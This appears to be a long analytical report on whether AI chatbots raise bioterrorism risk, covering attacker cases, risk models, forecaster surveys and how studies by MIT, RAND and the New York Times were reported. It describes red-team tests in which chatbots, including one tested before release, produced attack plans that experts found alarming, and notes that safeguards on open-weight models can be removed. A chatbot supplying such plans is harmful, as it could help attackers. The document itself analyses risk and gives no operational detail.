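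On New Year's Day, a Tesla Cybertruck exploded outside a Las Vegas hotel. CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say* reports that Matthew Livelsberger, a Special Forces soldier, had asked ChatGPT about explosives and where to buy things. The local sheriff called this a "game changer". OpenAI said that ChatGPT had given him information already available on the internet, along with warnings. Tucker, reporting for CNN, noted that the authorities didn't say what the answers were, so the only account of them came from OpenAI, which sells the product. Livelsberger also had years of military training, so he is a poor example of a chatbot making an amateur dangerous.

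The second American case shows more clearly what a chatbot does not do for an attacker. In May 2025 a man drove a car bomb to a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, killing himself and injuring others. The Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* describes an affidavit that says records from an AI chat application show the bomber had researched explosives. Prosecutors also alleged that a second man, who shared his views, had shipped him large quantities of materials and stayed at his home for two weeks, during which the two spent time "running experiments" in a garage. Of the stages from intent to harm, the chatbot may have helped with knowledge, while a human accomplice, if the allegations are true, helped with the materials and the practical work.

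The Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* reports that in the Finnish case, a 16-year-old allegedly used a chatbot to produce a manifesto and a plan before stabbing three girls at school. A stabbing takes no technical knowledge, so any help the chatbot gave was probably with writing and organising.

A chatbot can also affect whether someone attempts an attack at all. Jaswant Singh Chail, who went to Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021 to kill the Queen, had spent weeks talking to an AI companion that indulged his fantasies. Allen describes this as the only confirmed case of a chatbot helping someone to radicalise themselves towards political violence, though a French court was considering a possibly similar case. Encouragement like this could lead more people to try a biological attack, though it wouldn't make one easier to carry out.

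More cases may emerge. PowerTalk 1460's *Man Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Helped Wife Form Plot To Poison Him* (2026) reports a North Carolina man's lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT gave his estranged wife detailed instructions. The allegation is unproven and concerns one intended victim.

Cases of attackers using chatbots will keep turning up even if chatbots don't help them at all. If 40% of adults use a chatbot, about 40% of attackers probably do too, and detectives will find the conversations on their phones, just as they have long found web searches. To show that a chatbot helped, investigators would have to establish what it said and whether the attacker could easily have found the same information elsewhere. In most documented cases, they haven't published enough to tell whether it did.

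The choice of weapon is more informative. All five attackers or groups on Allen's list appear to have chosen bombs, blades or other familiar weapons, even though they had access to a chatbot that could discuss microbiology. That fits Mauroni's suspicion that violent people prefer weapons they understand. Five cases are weak evidence about the very rare person who would prefer a pathogen.

### What four years without an attack can prove

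ChatGPT has been available since November 2022, and nobody is known to have used it, or any rival, to carry out a biological attack with mass casualties. Sceptics reasonably ask how long this must remain true before it counts as evidence that the risk is overstated.

The rule of three, applied to years instead of attempts, gives a rough answer. If attacks happen at random, at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in *n* years is:

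P(no attacks) = e^(−rn)

If attacks occur independently at an average rate of *r* per year, the chance of seeing none in *n* years falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. So by the usual 95% standard, *n* years without an attack are compatible with any yearly rate up to about 3/*n*.

| Period without an attack, to December 2026 | Length in years | Highest compatible rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since ChatGPT's release | 4 | 0.75 |
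| Since leading models outscored most virologists on a test | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Since Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could help people with basic training | 0.26 | 12 |

The absence of attacks since 2022 can't rule out a true rate of 0.75 a year, or three attacks every four years, though hardly anyone believes that is the true rate. It is even weaker evidence about the newest models, which have only a three-month record. A rate of 12 attacks a year for those models is absurd, but we know that almost entirely from other evidence about biological weapons, not from three months without an attack.

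These figures are upper limits, so they don't support the alarm either. A true rate of zero fits the same record perfectly.

No deliberate attack is known to have caused a pandemic in the 81 years since 1945, and this longer record lowers the upper limit on the annual risk to about 3.7%. But nearly all of those years came before chatbots, so people who think chatbots have raised the risk can accept this record and still expect the next decade to be worse.

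Four years without a catastrophic attack are weak evidence against the view that AI has raised the risk. Suppose one person thinks the chance of such an attack is 1% a year with or without AI, and another thinks AI has raised it to 5%. The first would have put the chance of four years without an attack at 96%, and the second at 81%. An observer who initially thought the two views equally likely should now lower the probability of the second from 50% to 46%.

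The evidence is stronger against more dramatic claims. If someone had predicted in 2022 that chatbots would cause one catastrophic attack every two years, the chance of seeing none in the four years that followed would be only 14%. Anyone who made a forecast like that should be embarrassed by now, though someone who warned of a few per cent a year has no reason to be.

The calculation assumes a constant rate, which is wrong if models are improving and more people are using them. It also assumes that we would know if someone had used AI in an attack, but investigators might mistake a deliberate outbreak for a natural one or never find the attacker's chat history. Years without a known case are therefore less reassuring than the formula suggests.

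Hacking attacks are so frequent that a change in what AI can do shows up in company reports within months. But it would take 300 years without a biological attack to bring the upper limit on the estimated yearly risk of one down to 1%.

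## How likely is an attack, and how much does AI change that?

Most published estimates put the chance of a human-caused epidemic at around 0.1% to 0.3% a year, and suggest that a sufficiently helpful AI could raise it to 1% or more. These are educated guesses, because deliberate epidemics are too rare to calculate a rate from past cases. Forecasters estimate how many people would try, how likely they are to succeed and how many others would die, then multiply. The result is very uncertain, but the method shows which guesses matter most and which AI might change.

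### One history, two explanations

Biological terrorism killed nine people between 1970 and 2019, according to a count cited in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a study for the research organisation GovAI. Sceptics take this as evidence that hardly anyone wants to use biological weapons. In a Swiss project described in *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, most participating scientists rated the risk of misuse as very low compared with other criminal or terrorist threats. They pointed out that many of the tools had been available for years and only one large case, the anthrax letters, had occurred.

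People who are more worried accept the same record but, like Amodei, mostly attribute it to the difficulty of carrying out an attack. Both explanations could be partly right. David Manheim, who founded a non-profit that works on resilience, is very worried about custom-made pathogens, but also told Transformer that most people "don't want to do terrorism".

An invented example shows why the explanation matters. In one world, 100 people a year try to start an epidemic, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding. In another, one person a year tries and has a one in 100 chance. Both worlds would average one success a century, so their histories would look the same. If an AI gave everyone who tries a 5% chance, the first world would average five successes a year and the second would average one every 20 years.

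Counting attempts as well as deaths would help to distinguish these possibilities, but the counts are poor. Righetti cites a database of 130 attempts by terrorists to obtain a biological agent, of which 26 succeeded, but police don't publicise every case. The United States has had about eight public incidents involving ricin this century, or roughly one every three years, while some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it. Counts also leave out people who never tried because it was too difficult, some of whom might try if AI made it easier.

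### From a trial result to a yearly risk

Righetti's framework covers one kind of attacker: an individual or a group of up to five people, acting for no state or terrorist organisation, who makes a virus and causes an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. It multiplies six terms:

Expected deaths a year = people with the education and money × share who could make a virus × share who could also overcome the obstacles outside the laboratory × share of those who would try each year × chance that a release causes an epidemic × deaths if it does

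The next step in the framework is to consider what would change if an AI passed two tests. It would pass the first if, in a randomised trial, it enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to recreate a flu virus within three months. It would pass the second if it helped graduates write attack plans that averaged 7 out of 9 on a scale like the one in RAND's trial, where teams with only internet access scored about 3.5.

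These are Righetti's central estimates, with an arrow wherever AI changes them. The last row follows from multiplying the others:

| | Laboratory biologists with PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a known virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Could also overcome the other obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try, per million per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
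| Share of all attacks | 74% → 21% | 19% → 60% | 6% → 18% |

Righetti estimates that a release has a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, and that such an epidemic would kill about 2.5 million people. The yearly chance of an epidemic comes to 0.15% without the AI (one every 670 years) and 1.05% with it (one every 95 years). Expected deaths rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year, and would reach about 50,000 if AI also helped people find more dangerous viruses.

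The last row of the table bears on the dispute over whether novices or experts pose the greater risk. On these numbers, experts are the main danger today, but an AI that passed both tests would shift most of the risk to people with an ordinary science degree. They outnumber experts by more than 100 to 1, so a modest rise in their abilities would greatly affect the total risk.

Some of the sevenfold increase comes from assumptions that neither test would measure. Righetti assumes that twice as many graduates and laypeople would be willing to try if success became more likely. Without that assumption, the risk would rise about fourfold, to 0.7%. Better attack plans don't change the third row because Righetti assumes that the people who got that far with AI would be less able, on average, than those who get that far now, which would roughly cancel out the plans' benefit.

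### How uncertain the figures are

Righetti's 90% ranges run from 0.02% to 1.4% a year without the AI and from 0.15% to about 13% with it. The top of the range without the AI is higher than the central estimate with it.

The best-supported terms are the number of qualified people, which can be estimated from education statistics, and the severity of epidemics, which can be estimated from natural ones. The weakest are whether a known virus would spread and how many people would attempt an attack. In a survey Righetti drew on, forecasts of how many science graduates would try ranged from 0.01 to 100 per million a year, a ten-thousandfold difference. Righetti suspected that some respondents had misread the question.

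Historical comparisons don't establish the number either. Righetti found about two people in 30 years who might have switched to a contagious virus, which works out at about 0.01 per million graduates a year. A comparison with plots to assassinate a US president gives 0.1 per million, but that looks far too high, because 32 plots since 1945 in a country of 140 to 340 million people come to roughly 0.002 per million people a year.

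It is also unclear how long would-be attackers would keep trying. Righetti estimates that of the people who put in a month's work, about a third would still be trying after three months and 8% after a year. An AI that helped only the most determined would therefore raise the overall success rate much less than one that also helped people who give up easily.

Six specialists and five "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, reviewed the model. Their median estimates were 0.1% a year without the AI and 0.6% with it. But they had read Righetti's draft first, so anchoring may explain some of the agreement. On several terms, one reviewer's 90% range didn't overlap with another's.

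No published trial shows an AI passing either test. Active Site's trial found no clear benefit on easier tasks, although its main result is compatible with a gain of about ten percentage points. Anthropic's later judgement that Mythos 5.1 could help people who have basic training is more worrying, but it doesn't include an estimate of how many more of them would succeed, which Righetti's model requires as an input.

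### Which attackers to fear

Righetti suggests treating the model's estimate as a lower limit on the biological risk from such an AI, because the model leaves out states and larger groups. Mauroni quotes Rebecca Hersman, who used to run the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson as criticizing the field as "overly focused on a single 'lone wolf virus terrorist' model".

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, compare weak and powerful attackers. In their model, an attacker must complete a chain of steps, and the chance of completing each one rises along an S-shaped curve as the attacker's power increases. Weak attackers far outnumber powerful ones, but the model implies that if an attack happened, a powerful attacker would probably be behind it.

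An example with invented numbers shows how this can be true. Suppose an amateur has a 30% chance of passing each step and a professional team has a 90% chance. Over eight steps, the team is 3⁸, or about 6,600, times as likely to succeed. Even if there were 1,000 amateurs for every team, an attack would more likely come from the team. With three fewer steps, the team's advantage falls to 3⁵, or 243, and the 1,000 amateurs together become about four times as likely as the team to cause an attack.

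So an AI that removed a few steps could quickly change who the most likely attacker is. Sandberg and Nelson also find that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits attackers most.

Montague (2023) summarises this paper as saying that amateurs, as a class, pose most of the danger, but that is closer to what the model predicts after several steps are removed than to the paper's main finding. Montague also notes the paper's warning that one exceptionally hard step could overturn its conclusion about which attackers matter most.

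### What forecasters expected

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a Forecasting Research Institute study by Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Righetti's model draws on this survey, so the two aren't independent.

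The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if an AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants expected that to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

Taken literally, the median expert's forecast should now be 1.5%. But when Parry and colleagues surveyed a different panel after o3 had passed the test, the median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3%. The panels and questions differed somewhat, which probably explains part of the gap. Another likely reason is that experts who thought the ability was years away imagined a much more powerful AI, with many other abilities that o3 lacked when it passed. The 1.5% is therefore weak evidence about the risk from AI systems that merely score well on the test.

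Parry and colleagues' forecasters also varied widely around the median. A quarter put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more. The second figure is 200 times the first, and the gap would be wider if it included the most extreme views on each side.

Parry and colleagues then showed the panel the results of Active Site's trial. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their forecasts, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell to 0.2%. The forecasts also moved closer together, but participants had seen one another's answers as well as the trial results, so some may have followed the group.

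If a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with chatbots and 5% without, the median forecast would be 0.7%. These forecasters therefore think a fivefold benefit in the laboratory would roughly double the risk. That seems sensible, since laboratory skill is only one of the obstacles, and the question also covered accidental releases.

Williams and colleagues found that experts expected safeguards to remove about nine-tenths of the risk added by AI. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a flu virus. That fell to 0.4% if the law also required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders, and if the most capable models stayed closed and had strong protection against misuse. This was a forecast of the measures' combined effect, not a test of any of them, and it assumes there are no capable open-weight models.

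*What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports on a 2022 tournament in which 169 forecasters compared the dangers of AI, nuclear weapons and biology. Both the experts and the superforecasters thought biology was the least likely of the three to cause a catastrophe or human extinction.

### How two careful people end up a hundred times apart

A shorter version of the calculation shows how such large disagreements can arise without anyone being careless. All the numbers here are invented:

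| | Relaxed forecaster | Worried forecaster | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year | 0.4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Chance of making the virus | 1% | 4% | 4 |
| Chance of releasing it without being stopped | 30% | 60% | 2 |
| Chance that it spreads widely | 8% | 40% | 5 |
| Chance of an epidemic each year | about 0.01% | about 1% | 100 |

The two forecasters differ by at most fivefold on any one number, and each could defend all of their own numbers. But the ratios multiply (2.5 × 4 × 2 × 5 = 100), so the first expects an epidemic about every 10,000 years and the second about every 100. If an epidemic would kill a million people, the first expects an average of about 100 deaths a year and the second about 10,000.

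Suppose a trial convinces both forecasters that AI makes success in the laboratory ten times as likely. The relaxed forecaster's risk rises to 0.1% and the worried forecaster's to 10%, so they are still a hundred times apart. The relaxed forecaster's new estimate is only a tenth of the worried forecaster's old one. Better trials of AI can resolve disagreement about only one row of the table.

Righetti notes that Matthew Bunn and John Mueller used similar models of nuclear terrorism but reached vastly different conclusions.

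### Small chances of enormous harm

Attacks that will probably never happen can account for almost all expected deaths. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* uses earlier research on chemical and biological terrorism to estimate that an attack killing ten times as many people is about a third as likely. If that pattern holds, an attack that kills a million people is about 1,000 times less likely than one that kills a single person, but adds about 1,000 times as much to expected deaths.

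The paper extends the pattern to an attack that kills more than five billion people. Assuming one biological attack a year, it puts the yearly chance of one that large at about 0.0014%. That alone would mean about 70,000 expected deaths a year, although biological terrorism killed nine people in half a century. The paper calls this extrapolation "naive", and nearly all the expected deaths come from an attack far larger than any observed.

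Righetti's figures are less extreme, but they also depend on rare disasters. Most of Righetti's sources on past epidemics imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers that average to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. The figure of 2,000 "expected" deaths a year is the median of many simulations, not the average, which would be about four times as high if the results have the skewed shape that is usual for this kind of calculation.

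The objection to these calculations is that people can use them to justify almost anything, since anyone can raise the total by imagining a bigger disaster. The total also depends on a probability that no evidence could settle. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing eight billion people comes to 8,000 expected deaths a year, while a one-in-a-billion chance comes to eight.

The same arithmetic can also support the opposite policy, using a probability that is just as invented as the first one. If blocking virology questions had a one-in-100,000 chance each year of delaying a vaccine that would have saved 100 million lives, the blocks would cause 1,000 expected deaths a year.

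This is a strong objection to calculations about human extinction, where the stakes are almost unlimited and there is little evidence for the probabilities. It is weaker against Righetti's estimate, because the world has already seen epidemics on the scale Righetti considers, and specialists can at least debate each term in the probability. Righetti concludes that the risk "demands action, but not overreaction", and that work on it has to compete for money with work on natural pandemics and other health threats.

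These calculations are more reliable for comparing safety measures than for ranking AI against other dangers. If DNA screening stopped half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, both hypothetical forecasters would agree that it halved the risk. But their estimates of the number of lives saved would still differ by a factor of a hundred, so they would disagree about how much it was worth spending on screening.

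## How studies became headlines, and who gains

Most people hear about this research through headlines, which have often claimed more than the researchers found. Some made the findings sound more alarming than they were and others more reassuring, and in several cases the exaggeration began with the researchers or their publicity. Each side also accuses the other of profiting from the exaggeration. Those accusations have some basis, but they aren't evidence of how dangerous a chatbot is.

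### An hour in a classroom

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a class at MIT that Kevin Esvelt devised. Three groups of three or four people, none with graduate training in science, spent an hour asking GPT-4 and other chatbots to help them cause a pandemic. The paper is based on what each group reported finding. Nobody made anything. No group worked without a chatbot, and students could also use search engines on their own devices, so it isn't clear how much of what they learned came from the chatbots.

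The researchers acknowledged the limits of the class in their methods section, calling it "a qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments". They also conceded that chatbots "cannot yet walk non-experts through the process of reliably causing new pandemics". But in the abstract, which far more people read, they went further than an hour of questioning chatbots can support, concluding that chatbots would make pandemic agents "widely accessible" as soon as scientists credibly identified them, even to people with little or no laboratory training.

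The press coverage varied. The Decoder's *Chatbots allow people with no lab training to create pandemic viruses* reported a prediction as something already true. It also credited the study to "Cambridge and Harvard Universities", apparently confusing Cambridge, Massachusetts, where MIT is based, with the University of Cambridge in England. Business Insider's *AI chatbots helped college students come up with new pandemic pathogens* (2023) called the pathogens new, although they were all already in the scientific literature. Further down, it reported that chatbots couldn't yet do this for people without expertise. Axios' *Another AI threat* (2023) was also alarming, but it noted that designing a virus on a screen "is not the same as engineering it in a lab".

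Vox ran an article by the Oxford researcher Jonas Sandbrink under a headline saying that ChatGPT could make bioterrorism "horrifyingly easy". In the paper behind the article, *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), Sandbrink had called it "an open question" whether chatbots taught such subjects any better than a search engine. Editors usually write headlines, so "horrifyingly easy" may not have been Sandbrink's phrase. But Matsakis (2023), in *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*, presented it as the researcher's own claim. By 2024 the think tank ITIF was attributing the claim to "experts" and had changed "could" to "would".

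According to the essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a *Science* news story about the exercise led to many other reports that helped make senior policymakers aware of the issue. That autumn the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, warned that AI could make biological weapons easier to build, and President Biden's executive order called for an investigation of the danger.

A policy paper on open models from the Centre for the Governance of AI also cited the one-hour classroom exercise. In *Propaganda or Science*, the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn followed up every biosecurity citation in the policy paper and found that, apart from statements by AI companies whose data outsiders couldn't see, the case rested on one "extremely questionable" experiment without a control group. The policy paper also cited Sandbrink's paper, which cited the classroom exercise, so anyone counting citations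 would have counted it twice.

1a3orn also exaggerated, by describing the policy paper as an argument for banning powerful open models. People replying under *Propaganda or Science* pointed out a footnote in the paper disclaiming any view that existing models were too risky. 1a3orn agreed that the distinction between current and future models had deserved more attention, but added that the paper recommended policies for the near future while making predictions about distant models.

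### RAND's two reports

RAND published its study of attack planning in two parts. In the interim report of October 2023, Mouton and colleagues found that chatbots could produce worrying text, but left the effect on real operations to future research. RAND was equally careful in its newsletter, where *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (2023) said it "remains to be seen" whether chatbots added to the threat from information already online. Dark Reading left that question out of its headline, *Chatbot Offers Roadmap for How to Conduct a Bio Weapons Attack*.

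The final report, in January 2024, included the missing comparison and found no statistically significant difference between plans written with and without a chatbot. Mouton and colleagues also noted that the chatbots' worrying answers generally mirrored information already on the internet, which suggested to them that chatbots "do not substantially increase the risks" associated with planning an attack. RAND's *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), another issue of the newsletter, left out the word "substantially". It said that the models then available "do not increase the operational risk" and are "not capable of helping to facilitate or plan such an attack".

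The trial was too small to establish that. Walsh (2024), writing for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, also objected that the trial tested only planning, so it couldn't support a conclusion about the risk of an attack as a whole. Walsh made the same objection to OpenAI's summary of its GPT-4 trial, which referred to "biological threat creation" although participants had only looked for information.

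Walsh added that with more participants, the same differences in scores could have been statistically significant. That is a fair criticism of OpenAI's trial. But in RAND's trial, the teams with chatbots scored slightly lower, so the same difference in a bigger trial would have suggested that chatbots hindered them.

ITIF thought the final report "essentially reverses the tone" of the first. The tone did change, but the findings don't conflict, because a chatbot can produce worrying text without improving anyone's plan. The order of publication mattered more, since the alarming report came out about two weeks before Biden's executive order and the reassuring one nearly three months after it.

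Some people in the AI safety community publicised the second result. One, who had passed on earlier claims about the danger, shared it in a forum post, *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, because "it seems important to boost this negative result". On another forum, LessWrong, the same post had first appeared under a title about what RAND "doesn't believe". Whoever changed the title reasoned that such a large and messy organisation doesn't hold beliefs that specific. The new title was still too strong, for the same reason that RAND's newsletter was.

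In December 2025, RAND published the paper in which Brent and McKelvey argue that current models do increase the risk and that flawed tests may create a false sense of security. Anyone who writes that "RAND found" chatbots to be safe or dangerous should name the researchers and the date.

### The New York Times investigation

The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), an investigation by Gabriel J.X. Dance, opens with David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist whom an AI company had hired to test a chatbot before its release. One evening in the summer of 2025, the chatbot produced a plan for an attack, answering questions Relman hadn't thought to ask, with a "deviousness and cunning that I just found chilling". Relman took a walk to recover. The company then added some safeguards, which Relman considered insufficient. A confidentiality agreement prevents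 Relman from naming the product, so readers can't find out how the released version behaves.

The rest of the article is mostly about models that the public could use. Esvelt and other scientists gave the newspaper more than a dozen chatbot conversations, which it showed to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security found some of the chatbots' ideas "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought some of the answers could help skilled biologists refine a plan.

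All three companies replied that the conversations didn't contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, distinguished "plausible-sounding text" from what a person would need to act. Google said its newest models no longer answered the more serious questions, but the Times cited a new report in which Google's latest model was worse than its leading rivals at refusing dangerous biological requests.

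Sceptical biologists told the Times that the information was already online and that making a deadly virus takes years of practice. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, compared a virus to a Swiss watch that an amateur could never take apart and put back together. But he was worried about experienced people using AI. The newspaper also reported that most experts still think a major biological catastrophe is unlikely.

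The conversations are good evidence that safeguards on consumer products let through answers that specialists find alarming. They are weaker evidence of uplift, because the article doesn't report what the same people could have found without a chatbot. Esvelt also knows what to ask and can recognise a good answer, unlike a novice. Relman's experience is stronger evidence of uplift, since the chatbot apparently added to an expert's knowledge, but it supports the worry about trained people more than the one about beginners.

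Other outlets shortened the story in different ways. Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* noted near the top that the experts still considered a major attack unlikely. Newser's *On This AI Front, 'Very Large Potential for Destruction'* (2026) left out both that view and the companies' denials, and said that chatbots "are quietly teaching how to build bioweapons".

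The OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Instructions for Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), an entry in an automated database, went further and classed the story as an "AI Incident", the database's category for harm that has happened, instead of a "hazard". A machine wrote the entry, which doesn't represent the OECD's official view. One reason for the classification was a case mentioned in the article, in which Indian police had arrested a doctor accused of plotting a ricin attack after consulting ChatGPT and Google's AI search. The police made the arrest before any attack took place.

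*Five Things* (2026), a biosecurity newsletter, said "I don't love the article" but welcomed coverage of the subject in such a large newspaper.

### What gets lost

When a study becomes a headline, the first detail lost is usually the comparison with what people could find without AI. A headline about what students found with a chatbot reads the same whether a search engine would have given them nearly all of it or almost none.

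Writers also treat having information as if it were the ability to use it. The Times reports that in 2023 Esvelt asked ChatGPT to help assemble a pathogen, put the unassembled parts in test tubes, and had a colleague take them to a White House meeting. Hiebert's *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What’s the Real Risk?* names Claude as the chatbot and concludes that the stunt "confirmed" that anyone with an internet connection can now "conceivably" create a weapon of mass destruction. The test tubes showed that people can buy worrying materials, but Esvelt is a professional genetic engineer, and nobody put the parts together.

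Headlines tend to turn "we cannot rule it out" into "it can", as they did with ChatGPT Agent. This confusion will probably get worse as companies' own wording gets closer to "it can". Transformer notes that in December 2025 OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. A reader in a hurry could easily miss that this means the model had not yet reached that point.

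People also apply results to the wrong version of a model. Relman tested a chatbot before the company had finished adding safeguards, so the result may not apply to the product customers received. RAND left the safeguards on, so, as a commenter on LessWrong pointed out, its finding applies better to chatbots that companies control than to open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove. ITIF nevertheless cited that finding when arguing that a ban on open models would have been a severe overreaction.

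In an otherwise alarming article, the Times reports that a study "backed by AI companies", apparently Active Site's trial, found that chatbots aren't particularly helpful for the full range of tasks needed to make a virus. That is more reassuring than the result justifies, because the trial was too imprecise to rule out a substantial benefit.

### Who gains from alarm

A warning can work as an advertisement, because a model that could almost help build a weapon sounds impressive. Companies issue such warnings when they launch products, but when the Times showed OpenAI, Google and Anthropic evidence that their chatbots were dangerous, all three played it down. These public statements broadly fit the companies' interests, since a company gains most when people believe that its technology is powerful and its product is safe. *Five Things* relays a more generous view, that Anthropic was trying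 to act responsibly when it withheld Mythos despite investment pressure. Withholding a product can be expensive, though exclusivity also brings good publicity.

Alarm can also help a company against its rivals. Matsakis reported in 2023 that people repeatedly cited bioweapons as a reason for caution about open models, which compete with the closed ones that OpenAI and Anthropic sell. ITIF quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling for regulation of models "that could help create novel biological agents". A rich company could probably meet such rules more easily than a small one, but the rules would also bind OpenAI. The evidence shows that the companies had an incentive to raise alarm, but not that they spoke because of it.

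1a3orn's accusation was about research funding. Almost all the papers the blogger considered bad had funding from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker concerned with catastrophic risks. One person who had worked for a funded organisation for 18 months replied that, with one exception, the grant-maker had never to their knowledge asked it to work on anything specific. They added that Open Philanthropy had also funded the institute that housed the researcher whose sceptical paper 1a3orn relied on. This is a decent answer to the charge that Open Philanthropy ordered particular conclusions, but a weaker answer to the charge of bias, since a funder that mostly supports worried people will get mostly worried papers without asking for them.

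Esvelt has interests of this kind too. The classroom paper recommends outside testing of models and universal screening of DNA orders, and it lists Esvelt as affiliated with SecureBio, which tests models, and the SecureDNA Foundation, which works on screening. Esvelt has also consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI. But people who believe in DNA screening are the most likely to set up an organisation to do it, so the affiliations could as easily be a result of Esvelt's views as a cause of them.

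Newspapers gain readers from frightening stories, and the Times is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which it disclosed in the article.

### Who gains from reassurance

Companies that sell chatbots have a reason to call them safe. Walsh warned that when AI companies pay for studies of their own models, readers will suspect a conflict of interest. Yet independent researchers often can't get the unreleased or modified versions that make a test informative, such as the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI gave its experts, which didn't refuse requests.

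People who build or use open models also have a stake. Staff of Mistral, which publishes open-weight models, helped write the 2024 literature review that found no immediate risk. A commenter on *Propaganda or Science* wondered whether advocates of open models deliberately talk as if the concern were about today's "little chatbot", because that makes regulation look ridiculous. The commenter offered no evidence of intent, and others replied that people on the safety side had also blurred the distinction between today's chatbots and the systems they worry about.

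The tech industry has fought regulation. Hiebert writes that California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most powerful models, after "a public relations blitz by the tech industry". The campaign is evidence that reassuring the public has commercial value, but companies might fight a bad bill as hard as a good one.

### What a motive can prove

A warning is weaker evidence of danger when its source profits from alarm, but it still gives a reader no reason to think the danger less likely than before. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. A disinterested laboratory would issue a warning 90% of the time if the model were dangerous and 10% of the time if it weren't, so its warning should raise the reader's estimate to 69%. A company that profits from alarm might warn 90% of the time if the model were dangerous and 60% of the time if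 it weren't, so its warning should raise the estimate only to 27%.

The motives of a study's backers matter less when outsiders can check the work. Active Site, for instance, registered its study in advance and used blind judging, which would have made it hard for its backers to skew the result.

Who gains from a claim matters most when the evidence is secret. In 2023 Anthropic hired the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific to spend more than 150 hours testing Claude. Gryphon's managing director, Rocco Casagrande, told Matsakis that his team was concerned by its findings on Claude and other models. Anthropic declined to comment further on the results, so outsiders had little to go on except the word of the company and its contractor.

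In a comment on 1a3orn's post, a SecureBio employee defended some secrecy, arguing that publishing a realistic route to a dangerous virus could lead someone to follow it. The employee admitted that a researcher who has misunderstood a secret example "is still wrong". 1a3orn replied that organisations seeking new laws on the basis of secret information must be "absolutely above reproach", and should pay trusted people who disagree with them to examine their reasoning.

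## Has doomer framing been accurate, and what does it do?

Past warnings about AI have been more accurate about what models would be able to do than about the harm that would follow. Warnings about hacking came true, but the AI-generated fakes that many people expected to swing the 2024 elections don't seem to have changed any result. It is too early to judge predictions of human extinction. The best experiments found no consistent sign that frightening stories about AI make people less concerned about its present harms. There is much less evidence about whether such stories damage trust, make people give up or attract imitators.

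| Warning | When it was due | Did AI gain the ability? | Did the harm follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models will produce fake news and spam (2019) | No date | Yes, in later models | Years later |
| AI fakes will swing elections (2023–24) | 2024 | Yes | No good evidence of a changed result |
| AI will supply the missing steps for a biological attack (2023) | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | Partly | No known attack |
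| People will misuse AI for hacking on a grand scale (2023) | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | Yes | Yes |

These four warnings are prominent but not a representative sample, so they can't establish a success rate. Few of the people who gave them were doomers.

### The model OpenAI held back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version because it was worried about misuse. The model still made basic errors, such as sometimes writing about fires burning under water. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which Amodei co-wrote while working at OpenAI, listed the misuses the company's staff could imagine: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts, and spam. It gave no dates or probabilities. OpenAI said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today" and called withholding the model an experiment.

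OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages and published the full model nine months later. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although outside researchers had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. Readers rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than the next largest version's, with average scores of 6.91 and 6.72 out of 10. MIT Technology Review reported at the time that some researchers thought the caution was pointless because others had already replicated GPT-2. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, whose members include OpenAI, called the staged release "a useful experiment".

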